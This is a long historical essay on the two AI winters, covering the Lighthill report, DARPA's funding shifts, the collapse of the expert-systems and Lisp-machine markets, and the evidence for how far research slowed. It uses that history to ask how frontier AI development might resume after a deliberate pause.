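# AI winters as evidence on how halted AI research resumes

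## The two funding collapses and why they bear on pausing AI

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence research, and interest in it, fall sharply. Conventionally there have been two, the first from about 1974 to 1980. It followed a hostile report on the field that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for the Science Research Council (SRC), a British funder of university science, and it coincided with tighter rules on military research money in the United States. The second began in 1987, when the market for expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, collapsed, and it lasted into the 1990s. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this account, arguing in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the field kept growing throughout the 1970s.

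Funding eventually returned after the AI winters, which makes them the closest thing on record to a test of whether people could restart AI development after stopping it on purpose, how fast, and from what position. These questions are no longer only academic. A deliberate pause is a halt or limit on frontier AI development that companies or governments choose for safety reasons, intending that work may resume. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day and the work of building their successors. Resumption is the return of funding, staff and research output after a slowdown, though these need not return together.

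### What hangs on the restart

A pause differs from a ban because development is meant to restart. If a government halts frontier development for two years and can have it running again within months, it gains two years of safety research and delays development by roughly two years. If the engineers scatter in the meantime and rebuilding takes another five years, the same decision delays development by seven. The government also could not change course quickly if a rival country kept building, even though the pause was meant to keep its options open.

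AI progress can also resume too fast after a halt. During the halt, chips may keep getting cheaper, and published ideas may accumulate without anyone trying them at full scale. This buildup of unused advances is called an overhang, and it allows a jump in progress when the halt ends. Developers could then go through several generations' worth of improvement at once, with less chance to test each step.

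At least one current proposal depends on getting this right. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail, the plan is to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". That fallback works only if the side that paused can pick up speed before its lead has gone. (Someone who wants AI development to end for good will read the same facts the other way round, and hope that restarting is hard.)

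### Three policies that share a name

Lifland proposes a full stop to frontier research and development. Teams would have no frontier work to do, so a long stop would raise every worry about losing people and skill.

A cap on training runs, the computations in which models learn from data, is much narrower because it forbids only the largest ones. Laboratories could still study, improve and sell the models they have. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) refers to a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month cap on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Anthropic has since placed a similar restriction on itself. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the stage in which a model first learns from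 a mass of text.

A slower pace lets all the work continue, with more time for testing and safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours this and writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls an outright stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The question of how research would restart hardly arises under a slower pace, because nothing has stopped. It arises in part under a cap, since laboratories might keep their staff and income but lose practice at running very large computations. The winters are most useful as evidence about a full stop.

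Even for a full stop on AI research, the winters are an imperfect comparison. Funders withdrew money during the winters, but researchers were free to continue with whatever funding they could find. A full stop would ban the research while many investors still wanted to pay for it.

### What the researchers were building

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1960s to the 1980s, used programs built on explicit rules and symbols written by people. Terry Winograd built a famous example, SHRDLU, at MIT for his 1971 thesis. The user typed English commands and questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and the program parsed each sentence, moved the blocks with a simulated arm and typed back an answer. Winograd had written separate code for each verb. The program worked because its simulated world contained so few things, and Winograd later admitted that it was never reliable even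 there.

An expert system is a symbolic program that applies if-then rules, taken from human specialists, to one narrow task. Mycin, a Stanford system for diagnosing blood infections, used rules of roughly this form:

> IF the bacterium is rod-shaped and gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), AND the patient's immune system is weak, THEN the bacterium is probably *Pseudomonas*.

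*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes how people built expert systems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them against test cases. When the system got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the error and asked the specialist what to change. XCON, the best-known commercial example, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into workable lists of parts. Its first release had 480 rules. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, costly workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main language of American AI research.

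A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections, called weights, from data. Some early ones were physical devices. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, from the late 1950s, passed the image from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. It learned to recognise shapes without hand-written rules, by strengthening some weights and weakening others during training so that its outputs better fitted the sample images.

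Symbolic AI was the dominant approach when both winters began, but the breakthrough of 2012 came from neural networks. Although the research that attracted money in the 2010s was also called AI, it was mostly a different programme from the one that lost its funding in the late 1980s. This matters a good deal for the question of how halted research restarts.

### From 1966 to 2012

Haigh's columns and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the expert-systems boom with the present one, supply most of the landmarks.

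- 1966: ALPAC, a scientific panel with Defense Department, National Science Foundation and CIA sponsorship, reports damningly on machine translation. American funding for it dries up.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish a book on the limits of neural networks with a single layer of weights.
- 1973: The Lighthill report appears in Britain. In the United States, Congress bars DARPA, the defence research agency (ARPA until the early 1970s) and long the largest funder of AI research, from paying for work without a direct military purpose. An amendment of 1969 had already pushed the same way.
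- 1974 to 1980: The first winter, on the conventional dating.
- 1983: DARPA begins the Strategic Computing Initiative, which puts large sums into AI and cuts them later in the decade. Britain begins the Alvey Programme in advanced computing, which funds AI again. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project helps to unlock both budgets.
- 1986: Attendance at AI conferences peaks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish a method for training neural networks with several layers.
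- 1987: The Lisp machine market collapses, and at the end of the year DARPA abandons its autonomous land vehicle, the flagship of the Strategic Computing Initiative.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Conference attendance goes on falling for about two more years.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network by Hinton and two students, far outperforms its rivals in an image-recognition contest, and a new investment boom follows.

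The name "AI winter" dates from between the two funding collapses. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met in Austin, Texas, while startups were multiplying and anyone with a few months' experience could find a well-paid job. Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel there by describing a worst case. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the transcript. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that in five years the Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed because its vehicles failed to roll, Japan's government had left computing, every startup had failed and the large companies had lost interest. The backlash would be so strong that "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said that "some" already called this the AI winter, so the phrase was in use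 before the panel met. It played on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

Drew McDermott thought neither this outcome nor a milder version of it very likely, and the panel mostly agreed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. He put the chance of a repeat of the 1970s cuts to speech research at "nil". John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would turn away from AI and thought they would become better informed instead. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State foresaw an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

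Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most pessimistic panellist and the only one to explain how a collapse could happen. He said large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He expected those groups to disappoint, the companies' presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government to lose faith too.

The cuts came within about four years. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the apocalypse arrived "just as described", which is a little strong, since universities kept their AI courses and most of their established staff. But the cuts surprised even Ohlander, who worked for the agency that controlled the funding. A deliberate pause might go better in one respect, because a government that schedules it could arrange to keep teams together and document their methods for later researchers. Nobody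 had made these arrangements in 1987 because nobody had planned for a halt.

### Winters as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that nobody arranged as a test but that still allows a comparison of what happened with and without some cause. A famous example comes from London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies piped water to the same districts, often to neighbouring houses. One had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, while the other still drew from a polluted stretch of the Thames. The physician John Snow counted the deaths and found that cholera had killed more than eight times as many people per house among the second company's customers.

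Snow's comparison worked because householders had mostly not chosen their water supplier with cholera in mind, so sicklier families had no particular reason to end up with the worse water. He could also compare households with their neighbours, using deaths, an outcome anyone can count.

The winters are weaker evidence on all of this. Funders cut AI partly because the research had disappointed them, so slow progress both helped cause the cuts and followed them. If output fell after 1987, it may have been because funding was lost or because expert systems had little room left to improve, and budget figures cannot show which. A deliberate pause would also differ from the winters because it would halt a field whose progress frightens people rather than disappoints them. Comparisons are possible between countries and between branches of the field. In South Korea, for instance, AI funding and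 publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The decline in AI work is hard to measure because researchers renamed their projects, as Drew McDermott's sketch anticipated. Companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic" in the 1990s, and specialists in neural networks preferred to call their subject machine learning. Counting only work labeled AI therefore overstates the decline.

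### What to track

Funding is the easiest quantity to track and the fastest to change, in either direction, while the number of researchers changes more slowly. Schank told the Austin audience that a DARPA official had complained in the middle of the boom, "we have more money than there are scientific researchers". The agency could not fix the shortage by spending, because a doctorate in Schank's laboratory was by then taking five or six years. If a halt drives researchers out for good, recovery will take at least as long as training their replacements, whatever the budget.

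Papers and programs survive in libraries and archives, but tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people never fully write down, can be lost when a team breaks up. Computing power kept improving through both winters for reasons that had little to do with AI. Ordinary workstations overtook the Lisp machines at far lower prices, and AlexNet later ran on graphics processors, a cheap source of parallel computation.

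The time to recovery depends on which of these measures one uses. Senator dates the end of the second winter to the mid-1990s, when statistical learning was beginning to emerge from the laboratories. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. Attendance took longer still to recover. According to figures in Communications of the ACM, it peaked in 1986, fell to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, about a quarter of a century after the peak.

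## How the money was withdrawn

The two AI winters resulted from several separate decisions. The British decision is the best documented and the clearest case of a funder asking directly whether AI deserved support as a field.

### Why the SRC asked for a report

The SRC funded AI from its Engineering Board's computer science budget. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. A large SRC grant helped set up Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised.

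At Edinburgh, relations within the department were so bad that the university considered moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate one. Other departments were hostile too, partly because the AI researchers attracted so much publicity and did so little teaching (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*, citing an earlier study by James Fleck). Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. Most American AI researchers used one, so their programs ran on little else. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, and Stuart Sutherland of Sussex both argued for buying PDP-10s in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which contains Lighthill's survey for the SRC and four replies.

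Applications for AI grants were rising, and the council had to decide whether to spend much more on a field it already doubted.

Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, commissioned a report from James Lighthill, who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work in fluid dynamics. The council said it chose an outsider to get an unbiased view. But Flowers's letter to Lighthill, which Agar dates to 20 September 1971, included a remark about "plausible charlatans". That remark meant the commission was not neutral, whatever Flowers intended, and Agar concludes from the archives that the SRC gave the apparently independent report a preliminary steer.

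Even so, Lighthill was giving his own view. Agar traces his main criticism to a principle he held all his working life, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once held back a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months so that he could rewrite it for the designers of aircraft engines. This principle made him an excellent choice for a chairman who wanted a sceptical reading of AI, whether or not Flowers saw him that way.

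Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and corresponding with researchers, and described the resulting survey as a "highly personal view" by a lay person. He charged £491.40 for thirty-nine days' work. He finished in July 1972, and the SRC published the survey early in 1973.

### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, recognising speech, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical from laboratory data. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system, and belonged with biology and psychology. Category B was the "bridge" between them, and the letter also stood for "Building Robots". It included machines with a camera and an arm, and programs that played chess, solved puzzles or conversed about toy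 blocks. All of these imitated some human ability without doing a useful job.

Much of Lighthill's case followed from how he drew this scheme. If the middle category is a bridge, its only value lies in what it contributes to the other two, and a critic need only show that it has contributed little. The scheme may not have been his own. In the 1960s Michie had written a report for the SRC that pictured the field as a dumbbell, with computer science and automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a connecting piece marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

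Lighthill found some respectable work in automation and brain modelling, though less than the researchers had hoped for. In automation, general methods had done badly, and programs succeeded only when programmers gave them detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. His best example was Dendral, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. He called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and thought machine reading of handwriting was "completely out of reach". Conventional engineers had built a system for landing airliners, without help from AI, that was more reliable than a human pilot.

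He judged the bridge category much more harshly. After twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes. Lighthill admired SHRDLU, Winograd's program for conversing about blocks, and devoted a long postscript to it, but pointed out that a large computer had only just managed a slow conversation about a table top. He also quoted letters from respected scientists who expected an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s.

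Lighthill's report ended with the forecast that mattered most to a funder. He expected that AI would stop being a single field over the next twenty-five years. Automation would merge with engineering and brain modelling with biology, while work on the bridge between the two would lose first its prestige and then its money.

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows far faster. Sutherland restated the problem in terms of search: a program with *n* choices at each of *r* steps has *n*^*r* possible paths.

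Suppose that a robot can do ten different things at each step, and that its computer checks a million plans a second. The computer can check all 100,000 five-step plans in a tenth of a second, but the ten billion ten-step plans would take nearly three hours, and the fifteen-step plans about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search plans only three steps longer in the same time. This is why Lighthill thought that better hardware would not rescue the general-purpose programs.

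Researchers avoided this explosion in the number of plans by using heuristics, rules of thumb for which options a program should ignore. If a good rule cuts the ten choices at each step to three, the number of fifteen-step plans falls to about 14 million, and the computer needs fourteen seconds instead of 32 years. The rule may occasionally discard the best plan.

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but objected that people had to supply them. In a chess program, he argued, the intelligence lay in the formula that human players had devised for scoring a position, and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. Every new subject would need its own human knowledge, so he thought a general-purpose program was as remote as ever. He did not expect one in the twentieth century and declined to speculate beyond it. He was right about the twentieth century, and the expert systems that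 made money in the 1980s were the kind of narrow, knowledge-heavy program he had said would succeed.

### The replies

Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology, kept the letter B but had it stand for basic research. In Sutherland's view, this research had its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. Basic researchers need not care whether a mechanism is cheap, as engineers must, or whether the brain really uses it, as psychologists must. Sutherland argued that most of the new ideas in AI had come from this work, including the programming languages that everyone else in the field relied on. It also trained young researchers, so automation and brain modelling would both run short of people if the SRC stopped funding it.

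Michie compared robots to the wind tunnels that aircraft designers use as test equipment. He argued that aerodynamics, not "building wind tunnels", links aircraft design to the study of birds, and that AI researchers were trying to find the equivalent science for intelligence.

John McCarthy, who had created Lisp and led AI research at Stanford, made much the same argument in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, written after the volume came out. Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy considered the main business of AI, the study of information and problem solving in their own right. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy was scathing about the airliner example. Ordinary engineering can land a plane on a clear, straight runway with radio guidance, but a machine would need AI to land on a dirt strip that "might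 have cows or potholes".

Roger Needham of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory basically agreed with Lighthill. He denied that AI's useful by-products could justify it, because many of the techniques Sutherland credited to the field had come from elsewhere or were older than Sutherland thought. He called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities, and thought it would be as wrong to cut off everything under it as to give it privileged access to money. Longuet-Higgins, although he worked at Edinburgh, also accepted most of the criticism. He thought AI's main value lay in what it could teach about the human mind, and complained only that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research.

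The SRC could therefore tell itself that informed opinion was divided, and this was true.

Lighthill's critics had a good answer to part of his argument about the combinatorial explosion. Sutherland and McCarthy pointed out that AI researchers had known about it for years, and that the whole purpose of a heuristic was to reduce it. McCarthy admitted that some people had been too optimistic for a while about general-purpose theorem provers. But Lighthill's real question was whether a program could ever find its own heuristics for a new subject, and Sutherland conceded that no solution was in sight. He still thought the work was speeding up, and that nobody could know in advance how far it would get.

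Several of the concessions must have helped anyone who wanted to spend less. Sutherland, the field's main defender in the volume, wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the three leading American laboratories and that spending a large sum at once, such as £1 million, "would not be profitable". He wanted the SRC to send young researchers to America, attract some Americans to Britain, buy a PDP-10 and give generous support for five to seven years to anyone who showed real promise. McCarthy complained that AI had a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which people got a computer to do a new trick and published the fact without explaining how the program worked. Michie denied that British AI was in a bad way, but admitted that, as the founder of the oldest group, he was poorly placed to judge.

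Michie's stronger complaint about procedure was that Lighthill had not asked leading Americans for their opinions, even though the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. The list of some fifty people at the front of the survey included McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other Americans, but Lighthill had only read their work. The Americans gave their views after the survey was in print. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and ten others wrote to Flowers, according to Agar's notes, and Charles Rosen, who ran SRI's work on robots, wrote in June.

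### From a report to a cut

Lighthill did not recommend a cut of any particular size. His published survey contains no costed proposals and omits all the specific comments he had made on British projects. He assumed that the SRC's boards and committees would make the actual decisions in the usual way.

Those committees also had advice from a panel of computer professionals, which reported to the SRC's own Computing Science Committee and in 1972 had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. Lighthill's report, which opposed the core of the field, prevailed. But his report is hard to treat as the cause of everything that followed, because Flowers's doubts dated from at least September 1971. A more favourable report might have saved some grants, or it might have met the same doubts with the same result.

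Funding seems to have dwindled without any single order to stop. An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and at the SRC that lasted for almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another large programme until 1982, when the planning that fed into Alvey began. Williams (2024) calls the years after the report a lean time and notes that Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff by 1979.

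These accounts describe the damage in words and give no totals for SRC grants to AI before and after 1973, so the size of Britain's first AI winter, the best-known cut in the field's history, is unclear. Lighthill had approved of automation and brain modelling and had attacked basic work on robots and language, but without grant figures it is hard to tell what the council spared or whether its grants followed his judgements.

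Lighthill denied that he had done any harm. In November 1982 he wrote to John Kingman, by then chairman of the research council, that the changes his report prompted had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". The letter, which Agar prints in his notes, is obviously self-serving, but it suggests that the exercise reorganised a quarrelsome department, in addition to any judgement it made on the science.

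### Military money in the United States

American AI also depended on one funder, though a much richer one. DARPA supplied most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). At first it asked for little in return. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran DARPA's computing office, justified such spending by arguing that AI would lead to better military command systems. For the first ten to fifteen years of DARPA's support, researchers such as McCarthy and Minsky could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Large-scale support began in 1962, so this freedom must have ended between 1972 and 1977.

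Congress tightened the rules on military research in two steps, which is probably why accounts differ on the date. The first, a 1969 amendment named after Senator Mike Mansfield, covered the Defense Department's research in general, and the second, in 1973, concerned DARPA. Congress wanted military budgets to pay for military work and was not judging AI, which was one of the fields that had been well funded without much of a military purpose. The first step came nearly two years before Flowers wrote to Lighthill, so the damning British report did not start the pressure on American funding, though it did nothing to ease it.

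SRI's robot programme shows how the new expectations affected a laboratory. SRI had set up an AI centre in 1966 to develop machines that could gather and pass on information in hostile surroundings, and it chose to build a mobile robot called Shakey. Building a robot that could find its way about required basic research on planning, vision and language, and some of the results, such as the STRIPS planning system, have lasted. But the National Research Council notes that when the funder's expectations changed, the programme drew substantial criticism despite these achievements. DARPA eventually stopped funding the robot. One of Shakey's researchers, Peter Hart, went on to build expert systems, starting with one for geologists.

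Speech research was the other well-known casualty. Accounts again disagree on the date, with some saying DARPA's speech-understanding programme ended in 1974 and others 1976. The later date is likelier, because the programme began in 1971 and was planned to last five years. If so, DARPA let the researchers finish and then declined to fund a successor, whereas an end in 1974 would have meant cancelling the work partway through. The difference is relevant to a deliberate pause because a team that knows its closing date can finish its experiments and write them up, while a team that loses its funding mid-project may leave very little that anyone else can use.

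American AI as a whole may have kept growing in the 1970s, as Haigh holds in Communications of the ACM, even though it lost its least restricted money when DARPA changed direction. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and NASA also paid for AI that suited their own missions. DARPA's change did affect individual laboratories, but the evidence for the American half of the first winter is about what DARPA stopped funding, and nobody has shown from these cases that total funding fell.

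### The expert-systems market

In the 1980s much of the money came from companies, and they withdrew it one by one. Their favourite success story was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used on its customers' orders. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. An expert system depends on its rules, which someone has to update when the company's products change.

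XCON still seems to have been worth its staffing cost. If each of the 59 cost DEC $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only a guess, the total was about $6 million, a fraction of the savings DEC reported. Expert systems could save a lot of money for a company that sold complicated machines in large numbers. But a firm with a tenth of DEC's sales needed more than a tenth of the expertise, because it still had to employ knowledge engineers to keep the rules in order. Wages had also risen because AI specialists were in short supply, even scarcer than the experts companies had bought the software to replace.

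Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that stores a company's records in linked tables. Both came out of university and corporate laboratories at about the same time, and startups with academic connections sold both to similar customers. Databases became standard equipment and made Oracle one of the most successful companies in the world, while the market for expert systems collapsed. This is about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the AI winters. It counts against the idea that businesses lost interest in ambitious software in the late 1980s, and suggests that the main problem was how much skilled labour each expert system needed after the sale.

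Customers stopped buying the software, the consulting and the specialised hardware. Companies lost interest in the AI groups they had set up, but they had no reason to switch off programs that worked.

The market for AI hardware collapsed first, in 1987. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines with processors of their own design, and had to recover the cost of that design from a small number of buyers. The makers of ordinary workstations sold to engineers and scientists of every kind, so they could afford to improve their machines faster and charge less. Once a general-purpose workstation ran Lisp well enough, few people had a reason to buy a Lisp machine. The makers and their investors lost heavily, but the work became cheaper for researchers who only wanted to run Lisp programs. A fall in the AI industry's sales is therefore a poor guide to how much AI research people could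 still do.

### The end of Strategic Computing

DARPA had persuaded Congress to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative by promising military applications. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision needed only faster computers to work on a large scale. Programme managers would then combine these methods into working military systems, with a self-driving vehicle as one of the tests. If the methods were not good enough, the plan would fail even with faster computers, and a vehicle that could not drive would make the failure obvious.

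Work on speech recognition went well, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, but other projects disappointed, and the budget cuts of the Reagan years added to the pressure. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, but work the project had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

DARPA then quietly dropped the larger programme. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote its history, describe the agency's leaders as choosing to sweep it "under the carpet" and to redirect computing research towards high-performance numerical work, such as large scientific calculations. The money moved from AI to other computing research, and only people whose skills suited the new priority could follow it. Haigh gives no yearly budgets for the programme, so the depth of the cut to its AI projects is uncertain.

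Funding from other sources could last longer. An industrial consortium backed Doug Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could reason with, and the project continued through the worst of the second winter. When the consortium began to fall apart in 1994, a private company took over the project.

Who withdrew the money also affected who could bring it back. A research council or a defence agency can reverse its own policy in a single budget, as both the British and the American governments did in 1983. No one controlled the expert-systems market, so money could return from there only after many companies had separately decided that AI was worth another try. A government that ordered a pause could likewise lift it, but private investors now pay for most frontier development, and they would still have to decide for themselves whether to return.

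| Withdrawal | Who decided | Main reason | Size | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI, from 1973 | The SRC, after Lighthill's report | Doubts about results and about whether AI was a coherent field | No grant totals; four academic staff in Edinburgh's AI department by 1979 | Basic work on robots and language; Lighthill favoured sparing automation and brain modelling |
| American military research, 1970s | Congress and DARPA | Military money should serve military purposes | No total; Haigh argues that the field kept growing | Open-ended research, SRI's robot and speech understanding; applied work continued |
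| Expert systems, late 1980s | Many separate companies | Upkeep needed scarce and costly specialists | Market collapsed; no sales total | Software, consulting and corporate AI groups; systems that paid their way could stay in use |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | Buyers of computers | Ordinary workstations did the job for less | Market collapsed; no sales total | Specialised hardware; Lisp programming continued on other machines |
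| Strategic Computing, from late 1987 | DARPA's leaders | Disappointing projects, tighter budgets and a new interest in numerical computing | No yearly budgets | The land vehicle and the wider AI programme; money for other computing research continued |

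## How far research slowed and what can be compared

A field can lose a major funder without doing less research if its researchers find other money or manage on less. The evidence that AI research shrank in the 1970s is thin, and most of it comes from Britain.

### The case against a first winter

Haigh's argument in Communications of the ACM rests mainly on the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, which was the field's main channel for news and research abstracts in the 1970s. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, well into the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 19% a year before the report and about 23% a year after it.

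ACM's membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, while the share of members who belonged to SIGART rose from less than one in forty to one in eleven.

That comparison makes AI look somewhat stronger than it was, because computer science was growing much faster than its professional society. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. SIGART grew at almost the same yearly rate as those degrees from 1969 to 1978. AI therefore seems to have roughly kept its share of a fast-growing subject, which is still far from a winter.

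Printed mentions show a similar pattern. In Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English text, "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980, while "cybernetics" and "automata", older labels for related work, declined sharply. The rise had stalled only in the mid-1960s, which most histories call a golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 1977.

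Haigh thinks any slowdown hit the elite laboratories hardest, and that their researchers were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. As a result, people in the field remembered those laboratories' bad years as bad years for all of AI research.

All these figures measure interest in AI, though, and interest can grow while funded work shrinks. SIGART's membership count treated a student who joined out of curiosity the same as a professor with a DARPA contract. The group's bulletin later described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. That last group could have supplied much of the growth. Printed mentions are even weaker evidence, because a book attacking AI raises the count just as a book of results does, and critics were active in these years.

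By the 1977 conference, the audience for AI had apparently spread much further than the research. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the first major history of AI, noticed that MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the conference and that other laboratories had a smaller presence than one might have expected.

The evidence on funding at those four places is mixed. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding of Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much" when the agency tightened its management of AI after 1969, although it began to demand more interim reports and more tangible results. But DARPA also declined to extend its speech-understanding programme, which it had originally intended to fund for another five years. The programme had a budget of $3 million a year, about four times what MIT's Project MAC had spent annually on AI.

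Haigh is probably right that the American AI community did not shrink in the 1970s. These figures cannot show whether funded research grew, and Haigh presents them only as a first step.

### Britain after 1973

British researchers remember something much closer to a winter. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007) adds that the decade-long loss of confidence in AI also reached American academics, though to a lesser extent. Howe ran Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, so he was in a good position to know. But the introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues contains nearly the same sentences, so the two accounts should probably count as one source.

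In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Alan Bundy blames Lighthill for a drastic reduction in AI funding across the world. Bundy arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971 and remembers the period vividly, but his memories are good evidence only about Edinburgh. His claim about worldwide funding fits badly with what the National Research Council found about DARPA's largest university groups.

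Research continued even at Edinburgh, despite the loss of confidence. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a version of a programming language based on logic, and Bundy's work on getting programs to solve mathematical problems dates from the same decade. The department also launched its first undergraduate course in 1974–75, a second in 1978–79 and a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. Teaching is weak evidence of research, however, since a department that cannot win grants may well teach more undergraduates instead.

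Haigh and Howe can both be right, because British AI was too small to affect the totals. Michie estimated that it was at most a twentieth the size of American AI. If every British researcher had quit in 1973, the two countries' combined total would have fallen by about 5%, and the field would have made up that loss in about three months at SIGART's rate of growth. The loss would hardly have shown in an American society's membership list.

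"The first AI winter" is a reasonable name for what happened in Britain and to a few American programmes that lost their funding, but it is misleading for the field as a whole in the 1970s.

### After the 1986 peak

Hardly anyone disputes that the second winter happened. Conference attendance fell steeply after 1986, but the dates of its peak and of its low around 1999 are only approximate. IJCAI, one of the two general conferences that dominated the field, met only in odd-numbered years, so any combined total for 1986 either leaves it out or includes an estimate. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, whose attendance figures start in 1984, fills each gap with the average attendance of the meetings before and after it.

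AI Index also chose its "large" conferences by their size in 2019. A meeting that drew thousands of people in 1986 but later stopped being held would not be included, so this series may understate the fall.

The 1986 peak in attendance probably overstates how much research was going on. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the expert-systems boom increased attendance at the association's national conferences, whose trade shows brought it substantial income. Some of the people who stopped coming after 1986 must have been buyers and sellers of software. Their absence reflects the state of the market much more than the number of people still doing research.

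Printed mentions of "artificial intelligence" fell for longer than conference attendance did. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 2010 mentions were at less than a third of their peak and still falling, though attendance had been recovering for about a decade. Mentions of "expert systems", which were as common as those of "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, dropped even faster. The low points of the two measures are more than ten years apart, so an estimate of how long a field takes to recover depends heavily on which one is used.

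Commercial use also shrank less than talk of a collapse suggests. The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that valued the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, and estimates that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use. Without a comparable figure for the peak, nobody can say what fraction of the market had survived.

Universities seem to have changed least. Haigh's view that they kept their AI courses and established staff is based on a lack of evidence for large departures, not on a headcount, but ACM's model curriculum supports it. The 1968 version offered AI as a single advanced elective. The 1991 version, published four years into the winter, made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every student, though with only nine hours of lectures. Curricula change slowly, so some of this change reflected the 1980s boom.

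Grants became harder to win, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers more than it hurt professors with permanent jobs. A count of professors would therefore miss much of the damage.

### Research under other names

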